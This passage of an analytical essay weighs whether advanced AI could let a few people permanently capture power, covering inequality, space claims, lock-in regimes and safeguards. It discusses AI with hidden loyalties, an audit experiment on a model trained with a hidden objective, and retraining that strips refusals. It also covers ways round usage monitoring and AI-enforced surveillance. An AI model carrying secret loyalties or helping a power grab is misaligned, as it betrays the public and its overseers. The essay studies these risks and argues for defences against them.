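Drago and Laine also expect a freeze because AI could make it easy to buy talent, which has so far been surprisingly hard. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, but it fell far behind. If AI could do the work of the best engineers and founders, anyone with enough computing power could run as many copies as they liked, and brilliant newcomers without money would lose the advantage that has let them win. This assumes that AI becomes good at deciding which company to start, as well as at the work inside it, and that the best AI is for sale.

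Poor countries could get stuck in the same way. They have grown quickly by bringing in modern equipment that made their workers much more productive, but this would no longer help if the equipment didn't need workers. Natural resources would be a weak substitute for a long time, because they account for only about 5% of the world's income.

The economist Brian Albrecht complains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that he kept losing track of the separate parts of Trammell and Patel's argument, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Separating them helps, because full replacement of labour is enough to stop people from rising through work, but fortunes diverge without limit only if people also differ in how much they save or what returns they earn, and nothing interrupts the divergence. The whole argument assumes that property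 rights survive, an assumption *On Owning Galaxies* calls a failure of imagination.

Extreme inequality isn't yet capture, because voters could still tax the owners. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier while democracy lasts, since nobody would need high pay as an incentive to work hard. But they worry that capital would move to wherever taxes were lowest. At a 100% return, an investor who had split his capital equally between two countries could have twice as much in the low-tax one within a year by putting all his new investment there. A tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

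### First claims in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have far more energy than everyone who stayed on Earth. Davidson is interested in space mainly because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country has 90% of world output thanks to better technology. Eventually there will be little left to invent, and the others will catch up by copying. But if the country has used its lead to take 90% of the solar system's resources, the others can learn everything it knows and still have only a tenth of the resources.

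He is less sure that a country could take much more than its share. A country with 60% of world output might get 90% of the solar system if being first were a large enough advantage. But its rivals would have strong reason to stop it if they expected to be powerless against it afterwards. It might try to reassure them with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty.

The law offers limited protection. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans territorial claims on the moon and other celestial bodies, but Space.com's *Property and sovereignty in space* points out that a country could withdraw to protect the interests of its citizens and companies.

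Even a fair first division might not stay fair. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, people can sell their claims to distant galaxies, and the rich buy them up. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies, sold them cheaply and saw control pass to a few owners within a decade. It also argues that the inequality could affect how long people live, as well as how much luxury they have. If people can extend their lives for as long as they have energy, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. That matters only to people who would want to live that long, but if they sold their claims, they could never get the lost time back.

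### Whether a regime could last for ever

Dictators lose power when they die, their armies desert them, or stronger countries invade. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these limits. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their claim is about what AGI would make possible, and they say little about how likely it is.

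Medicine might one day stop ageing, but a ruler's wishes could also outlive him in a machine. An AI could spend years learning what he wanted, or a computer might run a copy of his mind. When a question came up that he had never considered, his institution could start a fresh copy, explain the situation and do what it decided. The institution could easily guard against damage by keeping several copies. If each of five copies independently had a 1% chance of corruption, the chance of losing a majority would be about one in 100,000.

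Death may not have been the main obstacle to keeping power. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing. On that estimate, most dictators lose power in some other way first, and a longer life would do little for a ruler who still depended on people.

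AI soldiers, police and officials would end that dependence if their goals never changed, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could regularly reset its systems to a tested state and have many copies check one another's decisions. If some argument kept changing the copies' conclusions, the regime could ban the argument or stop philosophical and even technological progress altogether, which a ruler who cared most about staying in power might accept.

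He could also afford to watch everybody. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Running one such machine day and night for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times what the world produces. But if computing became a hundred times cheaper and the economy a hundred times larger, it would cost less than a tenth of 1% of output. The regime might need far less surveillance than that, since it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for space without permission.

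Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the design of new beings as one development that could have extremely lasting effects. A regime that could design its subjects to be content might face little dissent.

Invasion is harder to rule out. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already dominates the world, with a large majority of economic and military power behind it. A dictator who had captured one country would still have to reach that position, perhaps by outgrowing his rivals, and could be invaded before he did. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a regime with such dominance could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could let everything stagnate. It could first make itself secure for a few decades and use that time to prepare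 for the next few centuries.

The distances in space make lasting control more difficult. If one galaxy conquered another, a third might not find out for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to police any colony the spacecraft founds. The AI would always be stronger than the colonists. It would enforce a short code against seizing others' property, creating suffering on a vast scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. No new spacecraft could leave the colony without a copy of the AI.

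The proposal is meant to let colonies otherwise live as they like, and Forethought would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce nothing more. But the same machinery would enforce a code requiring obedience to one family just as well. Forethought calls the plan a lock-in event and admits that a bad code could end moral progress. A single bug could also affect every colony. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one had a flaw.

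The same weakness applies to any regime that relies on copies. The one-in-100,000 figure holds only if the copies fail independently, and five copies with the same hidden defect are no safer than one. A regime might also discover too late that its AI had never shared its goals. Even if its subjects could no longer gain power by going on strike, they might still be able to cause destruction. Trammell and Patel observe that people can hold real power by being able to do enough damage, as well as by being needed, and advanced technology may put dangerous weapons within more people's reach. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could prevent this, though they are less certain about cyberattacks. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be stronger than ours, though we probably won't meet any for billions of years.

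A ruling group could also break up from within. Davidson imagines a hundred people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could band together and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to start, or might use AI to make a binding promise to stop. A sole ruler wouldn't have this problem, but he could change his mind and dismantle the regime at any time if he kept the authority to rewrite its goals. To make the regime permanent, he would have to give up that authority and live under his own earlier orders like everybody else.

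## The case that people could live well even under a few rulers

Life might still be pleasant under a regime that nobody can remove. The simplest reason is that in a very rich world, a ruler could make everyone comfortable while giving up almost nothing. Seth Herd makes the more surprising argument that a ruler with nothing left to fear would have no reason to mistreat people, and would probably become a better person over the centuries.

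### A small share of a very large total

Some well-off people in Silicon Valley worry that they have only a few years left to get rich before AI takes over all work and leaves everyone without a fortune in a "permanent underclass". Scott Alexander teases them in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026). He thinks the future will most likely bring either extinction or plenty for all, with only a small chance that a few oligarchs capture everything. He tells his readers that they would be fine even under the oligarchs. Their worst case, he says, would be owning a habitable moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

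Alexander argues in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grows a hundredfold, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution, sharing out 1% of it would keep people as well off as they are now. If it grows a millionfold, as it might once people had settled the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects the rich to share that much.

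If output per head grows by a factor *G* and people share a fraction *s* of it equally, each person gets *G* × *s* times today's average income. A share of 1/*G* therefore keeps everyone at today's average.

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), the full version of the hopeful scenario known as Plan A, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s. Sharing 1% of world income equally would then give everyone about $26,000 a year, twice today's world average of $13,000. Sharing 10% would give everyone $260,000, but sharing 0.1% would give only $2,600, a fifth of today's average. The table gives each person's income as a multiple of today's average.

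| Growth in output per head | 0.1% shared | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 200-fold | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A stingy ruler could make everybody rich with the solar system's resources, but might leave them destitute with only the Earth's. Growth on Earth would probably stop well short of a millionfold, because the planet could supply at most several thousand times the energy people use now.

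Today's world average income is also low by the standards of the people Alexander was addressing. A programmer who earns $200,000 makes about fifteen times that average. After 200-fold growth, giving everyone that salary would take nearly 8% of world output, shared equally. Giving everyone $1,000 a year would take only 0.04%. Sharing would therefore help the world's poor much more than it would help Silicon Valley, but only if it crosses borders, and most of what the American government redistributes stays in America.

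Alexander also reassures people who have savings. If shares kept pace with the economy, $25,000 in the stock market now would become $2.5 million after hundredfold growth. He admits that workers in the first industries AI takes over could have a very bad time before that growth arrives, and that their money might run out first. Suppose a worker with $25,000 saved loses his job and needs $20,000 a year to live on. After he sets aside the first year's expenses, he has $5,000 to invest. Even if that doubles within a year, it will cover only half of the second year's expenses, so his savings will run out long before the boom can help him.

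In the Plan A scenario, a citizen's dividend fills this gap. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the payment starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, because the government ties it to the supply of computing power. The dividend illustrates what a country in such a boom could afford, but it is weak evidence of what an unaccountable ruler would pay, because the government in the scenario still answers to voters.

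### Whether the rich would keep their promises

Alexander's confidence that the rich would share rests on the interest in charity that many people getting rich from AI have expressed, but they have expressed it while they still have customers, employees and governments to please. His earlier essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) gives an example of how such a commitment can weaken. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with all further profits going to a nonprofit. Alexander thought the nonprofit might plausibly have paid those profits out as a basic income. In December 2024, the company announced plans to become a for-profit with a nonprofit attached, and one investor spoke of wanting no cap on the gains.

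A cap that high hardly matters unless profits are astronomical. The promise was therefore worth most in the future that worries people, where investors also had most to gain from escaping it. A ruler who had already captured everything could break a pledge even more easily, because nobody could hold him to it. Someone who owned a moon in that ruler's galaxy would keep it only as long as the ruler respected their ownership.

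Giving people capital early might protect them better than promising them an allowance. Alexander supposes, for the sake of argument, that investments grow a thousandfold in the first year after the singularity and that everyone gets a basic income of $50,000. Anyone who saved half of it would have $25 million a year later and could live very well even if the payments then stopped. But savers would still need a ruler who let them keep what they owned, and people who had to spend the whole payment would be left with nothing.

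Competition among the rich could help other people even without charity. Alexander wrote the 2025 essay in reply to Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*. Laine had predicted that, at best, the world would resemble a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lived comfortably but nobody could move up in society. Alexander replied that the galaxy has 400 billion stars, more than 130 million for each of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires. He imagines each billionaire becoming the immortal god-king of a colony and competing for subjects by offering better living conditions. In his scenario, most subjects would never meet their king, and their neighbours would be about as rich as they were.

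People who could leave would have some leverage even if nobody needed their work, but only if the kings wanted human subjects and let them leave. Alexander also imagines plutocrats leaving everyone else on Earth and filling the galaxy with their own descendants or with people they had designed. He expects the plutocrats would treat those new people well. After a few thousand years, the people left on Earth would be a tiny fraction of the human population, and a king who could make his own subjects would have no reason to compete for them.

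### Who would own the galaxies

Plan A's epilogue describes how people might divide up space before anyone could seize it. People all over the world receive claims to distant resources, each averaging roughly one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and can sell them. A tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project kept this out of the main text because it worried that discussing which type of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

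Claims mean little without enforcement, and a supplement to the scenario briefly suggests the nightwatchman AI that Forethought later worked out in more detail.

Free trade would tend to concentrate claims that start out widely spread. Suppose a nurse and a billionaire each have a claim to a distant galaxy. The nurse might wait millions of years to get anything from hers, but she could use a house near her parents now. The billionaire already has all the houses he wants, so he won't miss the price of one. Both of them gain if he buys her claim, and he can make the same offer to thousands of other people. Through these voluntary sales, ownership of the universe comes to reflect who was rich on Earth when the trading began.

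One reader of the scenario doubted that the rich could buy much. If the claims were valuable, everyone would have an enormous amount of capital, and all the money on Earth might buy out only a small minority. This is a good reply if most people want to keep their claims, but if most would rather have something sooner, the price will fall, and a fortune worth far less than a galaxy could buy many claims.

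The epilogue treats the resulting inequality as tolerable because even the poorest people would be rich by today's standards. The critic who compared these sales to Russian privatisation answers with his earlier point that a tenth mansion adds little for someone who has nine, but twice the energy might let someone live twice as long. People's lifespans would then depend on how wealth happened to be divided in the decade when AI arrived.

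He also points out that people can be rich by past standards and still die of poverty. Hardly anyone in a developed country starves now, but people still die because they can't get medicine or housing. When societies got rid of famine and plague, other causes of death that money could prevent became more important. He expects something similar but milder after the singularity.

The objection is stronger as a complaint about fairness than as one about total welfare. People usually defend redistribution by arguing that a poor person gets more from an extra dollar than a rich person does. But if an extra year of life is worth the same no matter how long someone has lived, moving energy from a rich person to a poor one lengthens one life by as much as it shortens the other, and total welfare doesn't change. Someone who thinks early years matter more than later ones can still use the usual argument,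 but on that view even a person who owns just one galaxy will get most of the years that matter.

The objection is stronger against the idea that a ruler would lose nothing by being generous. Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. A ruler who can enjoy only one or two loses nothing by giving the rest away, but one who wants to live as long as physics allows shortens his life with every galaxy he gives up. Giving away 1% would shorten an immense lifespan by only 1%, which a mildly kind person might accept, but giving away half would be a real sacrifice.

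The prospect of a permanent division could also make the years beforehand more dangerous. People who expect to keep whatever they hold when AI arrives have a reason to grab as much as they can and to fight safety measures that would delay their gains. The critic doesn't think the prize for altruists would do much to offset this, because people would learn to look altruistic. He still regards Plan A as better than at least 95% of the futures he expects and would accept it gratefully, but he doesn't want governments to plan on a permanent underclass as though it were inevitable.

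### Comfort without a say

Alexander acknowledges that people with a generous share could still have no power. In *Open Thread 415*, he calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny group of technology oligarchs serious concerns, but says they have more to do with democracy, freedom and the meaning of life than with personal poverty. He thinks people should fight heroically to prevent them. His remark about the moon was meant to comfort people who feared being poor, not to defend oligarchy.

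One blogger finds it perfectly acceptable for the heirs of today's billionaires to own galaxies, provided that everyone else can safely enjoy an income of $10 million a year. A reader replied that this is wrong for much the same reason that it would be wrong to let an AI spare the solar system and turn the rest of the universe into paperclips. On this view, if twenty people own 99% of the universe, most of what matters about the future depends on what they do with it, however well they treat everyone else.

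The owners might also fill their 99% with people. One writer, worried about a bargain that would give China's government a fraction of deep space, estimates that around 10<sup>52</sup> people might eventually live there. A promise to share 1% with everyone alive today would do nothing for those people. Plan A's epilogue bans slavery and torture throughout space, which would rule out some of the worst treatment. A ban on brainwashing would be much harder to define, so a ruler might still be able to raise a whole population to believe whatever he liked.

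### A ruler with nothing to fear

Cheap generosity helps people only if the ruler is at least slightly generous. Herd thinks nearly anyone would be, and he gave the clearest version of his reasoning in the comments after his debate with cousin_it. In symbols, suppose that helping people costs a ruler *c* and brings them a benefit *b*, and that he gives their welfare a weight *w* compared with his own aims. He helps them when

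*w* × *b* > *c*

A landlord who cared only a little about his tenants might never lower their rents, because it would cost him too much. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could tell it to make people's lives better and give up almost nothing himself, so he would help if he cared about them even slightly (*w* > 0). Herd thinks *w* is positive for the vast majority of people, including most of those whom psychiatrists would class as psychopaths.

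Herd attributes much of the cruelty of past rulers to its practical benefits. In his account, Russian nobles treated their serfs worst when the nobles themselves faced financial ruin, and only a few were cruel out of sadism, though he says that everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models. Other disasters came from bad information. A regional party chief assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd believes that, under dictators, famines caused by mismanagement have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has. On this account, a ruler with an honest superintelligence would have no need to exploit anyone and would know what effects his policies were having.

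As Herd says, that ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler didn't want but was willing to accept. An honest adviser could warn a ruler that his plan would cause a famine, but the warning wouldn't save anybody if the ruler was willing to accept the famine. Herd's answer has to be that superintelligence would find a way to achieve the ruler's aims without the deaths. It probably could if the aim was more meat or steel, but it would help less if the aim itself required people to give up their religion or way of life.

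A ruler whose power was secure would also no longer fear losing it. For most of history, a monarch who lost power risked torture and death for himself and his family. Herd thinks that competition for power makes people worse, and that we have mistaken this for an effect of power itself. He expects a ruler who is no longer in danger to behave better quite soon and to become a better person over time, because he thinks people's characters adapt to their circumstances much more than we usually suppose.

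Herd expects conversations with AI to be the main thing that changes a ruler's mind. The ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point. He could order it to soften its answers, but he would remember giving the order, whereas people who deceive themselves in the ordinary way usually don't notice. After decades or centuries of such conversations, Herd expects most rulers to want other people to be free and happy, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. A ruler might still require everybody to celebrate "Samday" once a week. But Herd thinks most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy.

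Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%. He calls an outcome "good" if the people living in that future would approve of it on the whole, and many thoughtful people alive now would too. The main risk of disaster is that an extreme sadist or psychopath takes power. Herd guesses from his reading on malevolent personalities that less than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but he thinks they are overrepresented among the powerful.

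He calls his guesses unreliable and says he has spent limited time on the question. He also describes his uncertainty as relatively well calibrated, because he looked for better evidence in either direction and found none. That claim is too strong. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and nobody can check that for a kind of ruler who has never existed.

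A small group in charge might reduce the danger. Herd suggests that if the AI prevented its controllers from gaining anything by fighting one another, it could roughly average what they wanted, so one terrible person among them would do less harm. Suppose each person who might gain control has a 5% chance of being terrible. If their characters were independent, the chance that at least three out of five are terrible would be only about 0.1%. Their characters probably wouldn't be independent, because the same struggle would have brought all five to power, and people who seize power together tend to choose one another.

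Even a 1% chance of permanent horror is large, and Herd would avoid it if he could. He would rather nobody built such AI until we understood it better, and he thinks a slowdown or pause would be best. He defends a secure ruler only as possibly a lesser evil than giving very many people AI that could invent devastating weapons.

The weight *w* also leaves out the fact that a ruler can wish most people well and still hate some of them. Herd grants that rulers may hold grudges against particular people or kinds of people, but he expects the average to come out well. A high average would do little to help the people a ruler hated, since near-zero costs would make it as easy to persecute them as to enrich everyone else.

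A well-meaning ruler could do great harm too. Herd's list of dangers includes a basically good person who never recognises that conscious AI systems can suffer. One reader imagined good people giving bad people "incentives" to reform, then regarding the resulting misery as the bad people's free choice. Herd answered that the incentives could be different levels of enjoyment, with better behaviour bringing more. He added that a bad person who wanted to think himself good would probably get this same answer from his AI. The reader replied that Herd had already begun to make the idea more digestible.

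### Whether the ruler would ever ask to improve

Herd's most hopeful predictions require a ruler who keeps growing morally. Another reader of the debate doubted that many would, arguing that comfort makes people complacent. People often begin the hard work of improving themselves because something in their lives has gone wrong and they can no longer distract themselves from it. A superintelligence could prevent such troubles and give a ruler far better distractions.

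The reader suggested imagining a three-year-old in charge. The child gets whatever he asks for, and he faces difficulty or matures intellectually only if he asks to. We wouldn't expect him to grow into a good man, or even a tolerable one. An adult starts with more experience and some moral education, so he should do better, but the comparison makes it hard to assume that time and safety would be enough.

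With an endless life, though, even an unlikely request may come eventually. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 on any given day that the ruler asks his AI to help him become wiser. The chance that he has asked within a century is about 97%. But he might ask for something else first, such as a change to his own mind that removes any wish for advice. If the daily chance of the wise request is *p* and the daily chance of one that rules it out is *q*, the chance that wisdom comes first is roughly

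*p* / (*p* + *q*)

If a ruler is always three times as likely to make a harmful request that closes off the better path as to make a wise one, the chance that the wise one comes first is one in four, however long he lives. Extra centuries help only if he hasn't already closed off that path, so Herd needs some reason to think that harmful requests are rarer than wise ones to justify his optimism about the long run.

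Herd replied that he didn't expect anyone to have to change their values. He thinks the average person's values, backed by enough power and intelligence, would already be good for people. This claim is more modest than the one in his essay, that a ruler's starting values matter much less than centuries of secure reflection. It is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the ruler improving. But it makes the choice of ruler far more important, since it gives no reason to expect a bad one to improve.

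The AI's own outlook might also shape the ruler. An adviser that valued consistency would point out when he contradicted himself, and might gradually persuade him to care about everyone's happiness. A different adviser could tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. Neither adviser would have to lie or disobey. Herd expects most people who reflect to arrive at "roughly libertarian utilitarianism", leaving people free while trying to make them as happy as possible. The reader found this much too specific, and suspected Herd of assuming that other people think as he does. If the reader is right about the adviser, the people who train an obedient AI could influence what the ruler eventually wants.

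Herd admits that the early years could go badly. Leaders tend to collect flatterers, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful subjects, so he expects some to tell their AI outright to flatter them. He hopes that wiser advice and a long life would eventually outweigh these habits. But a ruler who became wiser might be unable to undo important choices he had already made permanent.

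Even a perfectly secure ruler might want to be admired. Another reader pointed out that many people today are in little physical danger yet worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd answered that this is far less stressful than expecting torture, and that the most straightforward way for a ruler to become popular would be to give people what they want. He also allowed that a ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of him, and said this needn't be very harmful in itself. But it would make half of Herd's test for a good outcome useless, because the approval of people whose minds the ruler has altered isn't evidence of how well he treats them.

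## The case that institutions and shared ownership would prevent capture

Seth Herd expects a secure ruler to be kind, but he would prefer not to test this. The alternative is to keep anyone from gaining that much control. The best reason to think this is possible is that if one group took everything, almost everyone else would lose, including most of today's presidents, generals and billionaires. 80,000 Hours expects powerful people to fight hard to keep what they have, and in democracies it includes voters, the media and civil society in this group.

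Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. Forethought argues that this gives even the most powerful leaders a reason to support strong protections now. It borrows the idea of a "veil of ignorance" from political philosophy, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold under them. But some people are less uncertain about their future position than others, and the head of a leading AI company may think his own chances of gaining power are quite good.

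Abundance gives even a front runner a reason to share. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) compares having 80% of a very large pie with having an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The average amount of pie is the same, but most people would prefer the guaranteed 80%, because each extra slice matters less than the one before. Let *u*(*s*) be how much someone values a share *s* of the total, on a scale where nothing is worth 0 and everything is worth 1. He should accept a guaranteed share instead of a gamble that wins everything with probability *p* whenever

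*u*(*s*) > *p*

If *u*(*s*) is the square root of *s*, someone with a 50% chance of winning everything should accept any guaranteed share above 25%, and someone with an 80% chance should accept any above 64%. Most people's desire for goods probably levels off much faster than a square root when the total is astronomical, so they should accept even smaller shares.

The calculation changes for someone who wants supremacy, because 80% of the final say is worth nothing to him. He will prefer even a small chance of having all of it. The bargain also has to be enforceable, since a front-runner could promise to share and then keep everything. Forethought had in mind a deal between the United States and China, which China would accept only if it could believe the American promise.

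### Noticing in time

Opponents of capture also have to see it coming and act together. 80,000 Hours illustrates how they could fail with an invented company called Apex AI. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with another big AI company, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Most citizens who ask an AI about the merger are using products made by the two companies that want to merge. Nobody stages a coup, so there is no single moment when people would know to resist.

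Some of this could happen without anyone planning it. AI advisers might favour their makers only because nobody thought carefully about how training could bias them. Change could also come too fast for elections to keep up. If output doubled twice a year, the economy would grow 256-fold between presidential elections.

Warning people can backfire too. Someone who thinks his rivals are consolidating power has a reason to move first, and a detailed account of how to seize control is useful to anyone who wants to. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers work that would-be rulers can't easily exploit, such as audits and transparency rules, and for now it advises most people to keep the risk in mind without working on it directly.

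If people might not notice in time, the protections have to exist beforehand. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of them, but thinks a lot of potential usurpers are opportunists. A leader might never consider a coup until an AI without restrictions told him that seizing power was the best way to achieve his aims, and then planned it so that he could deny serious wrongdoing. Preventing such opportunities might head off most attempts, but that may not be enough if a single success could lead to lock-in.

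### AI that refuses illegal orders

The most direct protection against a power grab is to make AI reluctant to help with one, as soldiers and officials often are. Developers write a document, often called a model spec, that describes how an AI system should behave, and then train the system to follow it. If the document requires the AI to obey the law, a plotter needs human accomplices again. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors call such systems law-following AI. Forethought would have them refuse to take part in coups or illegal hacking, or to help anyone get around a developer's security or build a hidden loyalty into an AI.

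The law may be unclear when it matters most. In a disputed election, both candidates may claim to be the lawful president, and the AI would have to choose between them or do nothing. Human soldiers face the same problem, but they disagree with one another, which makes commanders cautious. A million copies of one AI system would probably all reach the same conclusion.

Some steps towards capture are also legal. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power often use valid votes and appointments, and Forethought notes that giving AI a secret loyalty may not be illegal. Developers can respond by forbidding their models to help with capture, whether or not it is legal. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It asks Claude to consider whether the process is fair and open and whether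 the resulting power would remain accountable. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a looser commitment not to let its models undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

These rules cover more than the law does, but they require AI to make political judgements that many people would dispute. Because they are company documents, the company can also rewrite them. Forethought observes that internal policies are easier to adopt than laws, but also easier to drop.

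Even a good rule can fail if people find ways around it. Lobbying for a coup plotter looks much like ordinary lobbying, and finding a security flaw is the same task whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. A developer can review records of many sessions for suspicious patterns, but this helps only if a plotter needs many answers. A plotter with a robot army might need it to obey only one bad order. Forethought therefore wants armies to keep AI out of military systems until AI is far harder to trick than it was in 2025.

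The people best placed to evade the rules work for the developer. Technical staff often retrain models for research, and retraining can remove refusals. Senior executives may already have access to a version without restrictions, or be able to demand it. A company could require several people to approve any use of that version, or not make one at all. Either safeguard would slow research, and an executive under competitive pressure could honestly cite the delay as a reason to remove it.

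### Audits, shared access and whistleblowers

A model could follow every rule in testing and still have a hidden loyalty to one person. An alignment audit checks whether a model has hidden objectives. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Forethought concludes that auditors need the training data, the code and its history, because a well-hidden loyalty may require unusual code that is easier to spot than the loyalty itself.

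Companies can also make a hidden loyalty harder to insert. One team could write the rules, another could turn them into training data, and another could train the model, so a plotter would need accomplices at each stage. A digital fingerprint taken right after training would later reveal whether anybody had altered the model, but not a loyalty that was there from the start. Separating the teams also gives little protection once AI does all their work, so Forethought wants different groups of people to stay in charge of each stage even after AI could run the whole process. That would take more time, and detailed logs could cause a company trouble if a court demanded them.

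Sharing access is a way to keep one group from having far better AI than anyone who might stop it. Forethought thinks the worst case is for only one person to have a dangerous capability. Giving it to nobody is safer, but only if the guardrails can't be broken, because the first person to break them would have it alone. Giving it to everybody would prevent a monopoly but might arm terrorists.

The right amount of sharing depends on the capability. Forethought would share strategic advice very widely, with every political party and even with foreign governments if the public couldn't safely have it. It would give new hacking abilities first to people who defend important systems, and have them watch one another for anyone exploiting flaws instead of repairing them. It would keep weapons design away from the public but put it under several government bodies.

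Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's AI can't spread to every robot. This may help less than it seems. If an army bought equally from three suppliers, each would control a third of the robots, and past coups have succeeded with a tenth of the soldiers. The other two-thirds would have to fight back. They might do so if their makers had trained them to defend the law, since, unlike soldiers, they wouldn't wait to see who was winning. The suppliers might also have used the same company's AI to design their systems, which would in effect leave the army with one supplier.

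Whistleblowers are a last resort. Secure ways to report wrongdoing and protection from retaliation make employees more likely to speak up. But many of the frightening plans for seizing power involve replacing employees with AI, and a secret weapons programme staffed entirely by AI might have no one in it with a conscience. Forethought suggests training AI to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup, but the AI won't do this if that person has already made it loyal to himself.

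### Protecting against governments as well as companies

Most of these measures give someone, usually a government, new authority over AI companies. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

The danger is greatest if a government merges the leading companies into one national project. Such a project might be safer in some ways, since it would have no domestic rivals to race and could have better security. But nobody outside it would have AI good enough to inspect its systems, and the army would depend entirely on what it produced. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked why the American government wouldn't just take over the companies. The reader cited existing legal powers and the public's dislike of AI companies, and doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence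 would leave it to private companies.

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, complains that a few private firms are in effect writing the rules of a new political system without input from citizens. This concern and the fear of a state takeover can both be justified.

Forethought proposes dividing authority inside government as well. The legislature could approve appointments to the top jobs in a national project, courts could review how officials used the AI, and allied countries could have a say. Contracts could let both the company and the government veto dangerous uses. For military AI, Forethought suggests that orders pass through several officials, perhaps with judges able to block some of them, so that no single person commands enough robots for a coup. Each extra approval takes time, and an army that expected a fast war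 would resent the delay.

Other countries also limit the leader's power while they control things the leader needs. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, and new factories take a long time to build. *How to Make the Future Better* expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion.

It also recommends putting expiry dates on new institutions. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date is useful when nobody knows what the right rules are, but it only works if those who hold power under the old rules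 let them lapse.

### Who owns the machines

Divided authority might still decay if ordinary people have nothing that anyone else needs. Shared ownership is supposed to replace some of the leverage they would lose when their work stopped being valuable. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the machines that produce their income, assuming the amount of money is the same.

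| Arrangement | What people receive | What they could do if the money was in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Appeal to the owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Vote for politicians who can tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from assets that the government owns | Vote for politicians who also control the fund's shares |
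| Universal basic capital | Assets of their own | Vote as shareholders and collect dividends wherever the firm moves |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Assets of their own that they can disable | Shut the machines down |

Philanthropy could in theory last forever if rich people valued one another's cooperation and each cooperated only with those who gave to the public every year. Nobody would then want to be the first to stop. But the arrangement would last only as long as the rich didn't renegotiate it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

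State backing makes a basic income more secure, but only as long as the state keeps acting in the public's interest. A sovereign wealth fund adds the rights of a large shareholder, including dividends from firms that have moved to a tax haven. Alaska's fund pays residents directly, while Norway's pays for public services. But a fund big enough to support everybody would own much of the economy, and whoever captured the government would control the fund too.

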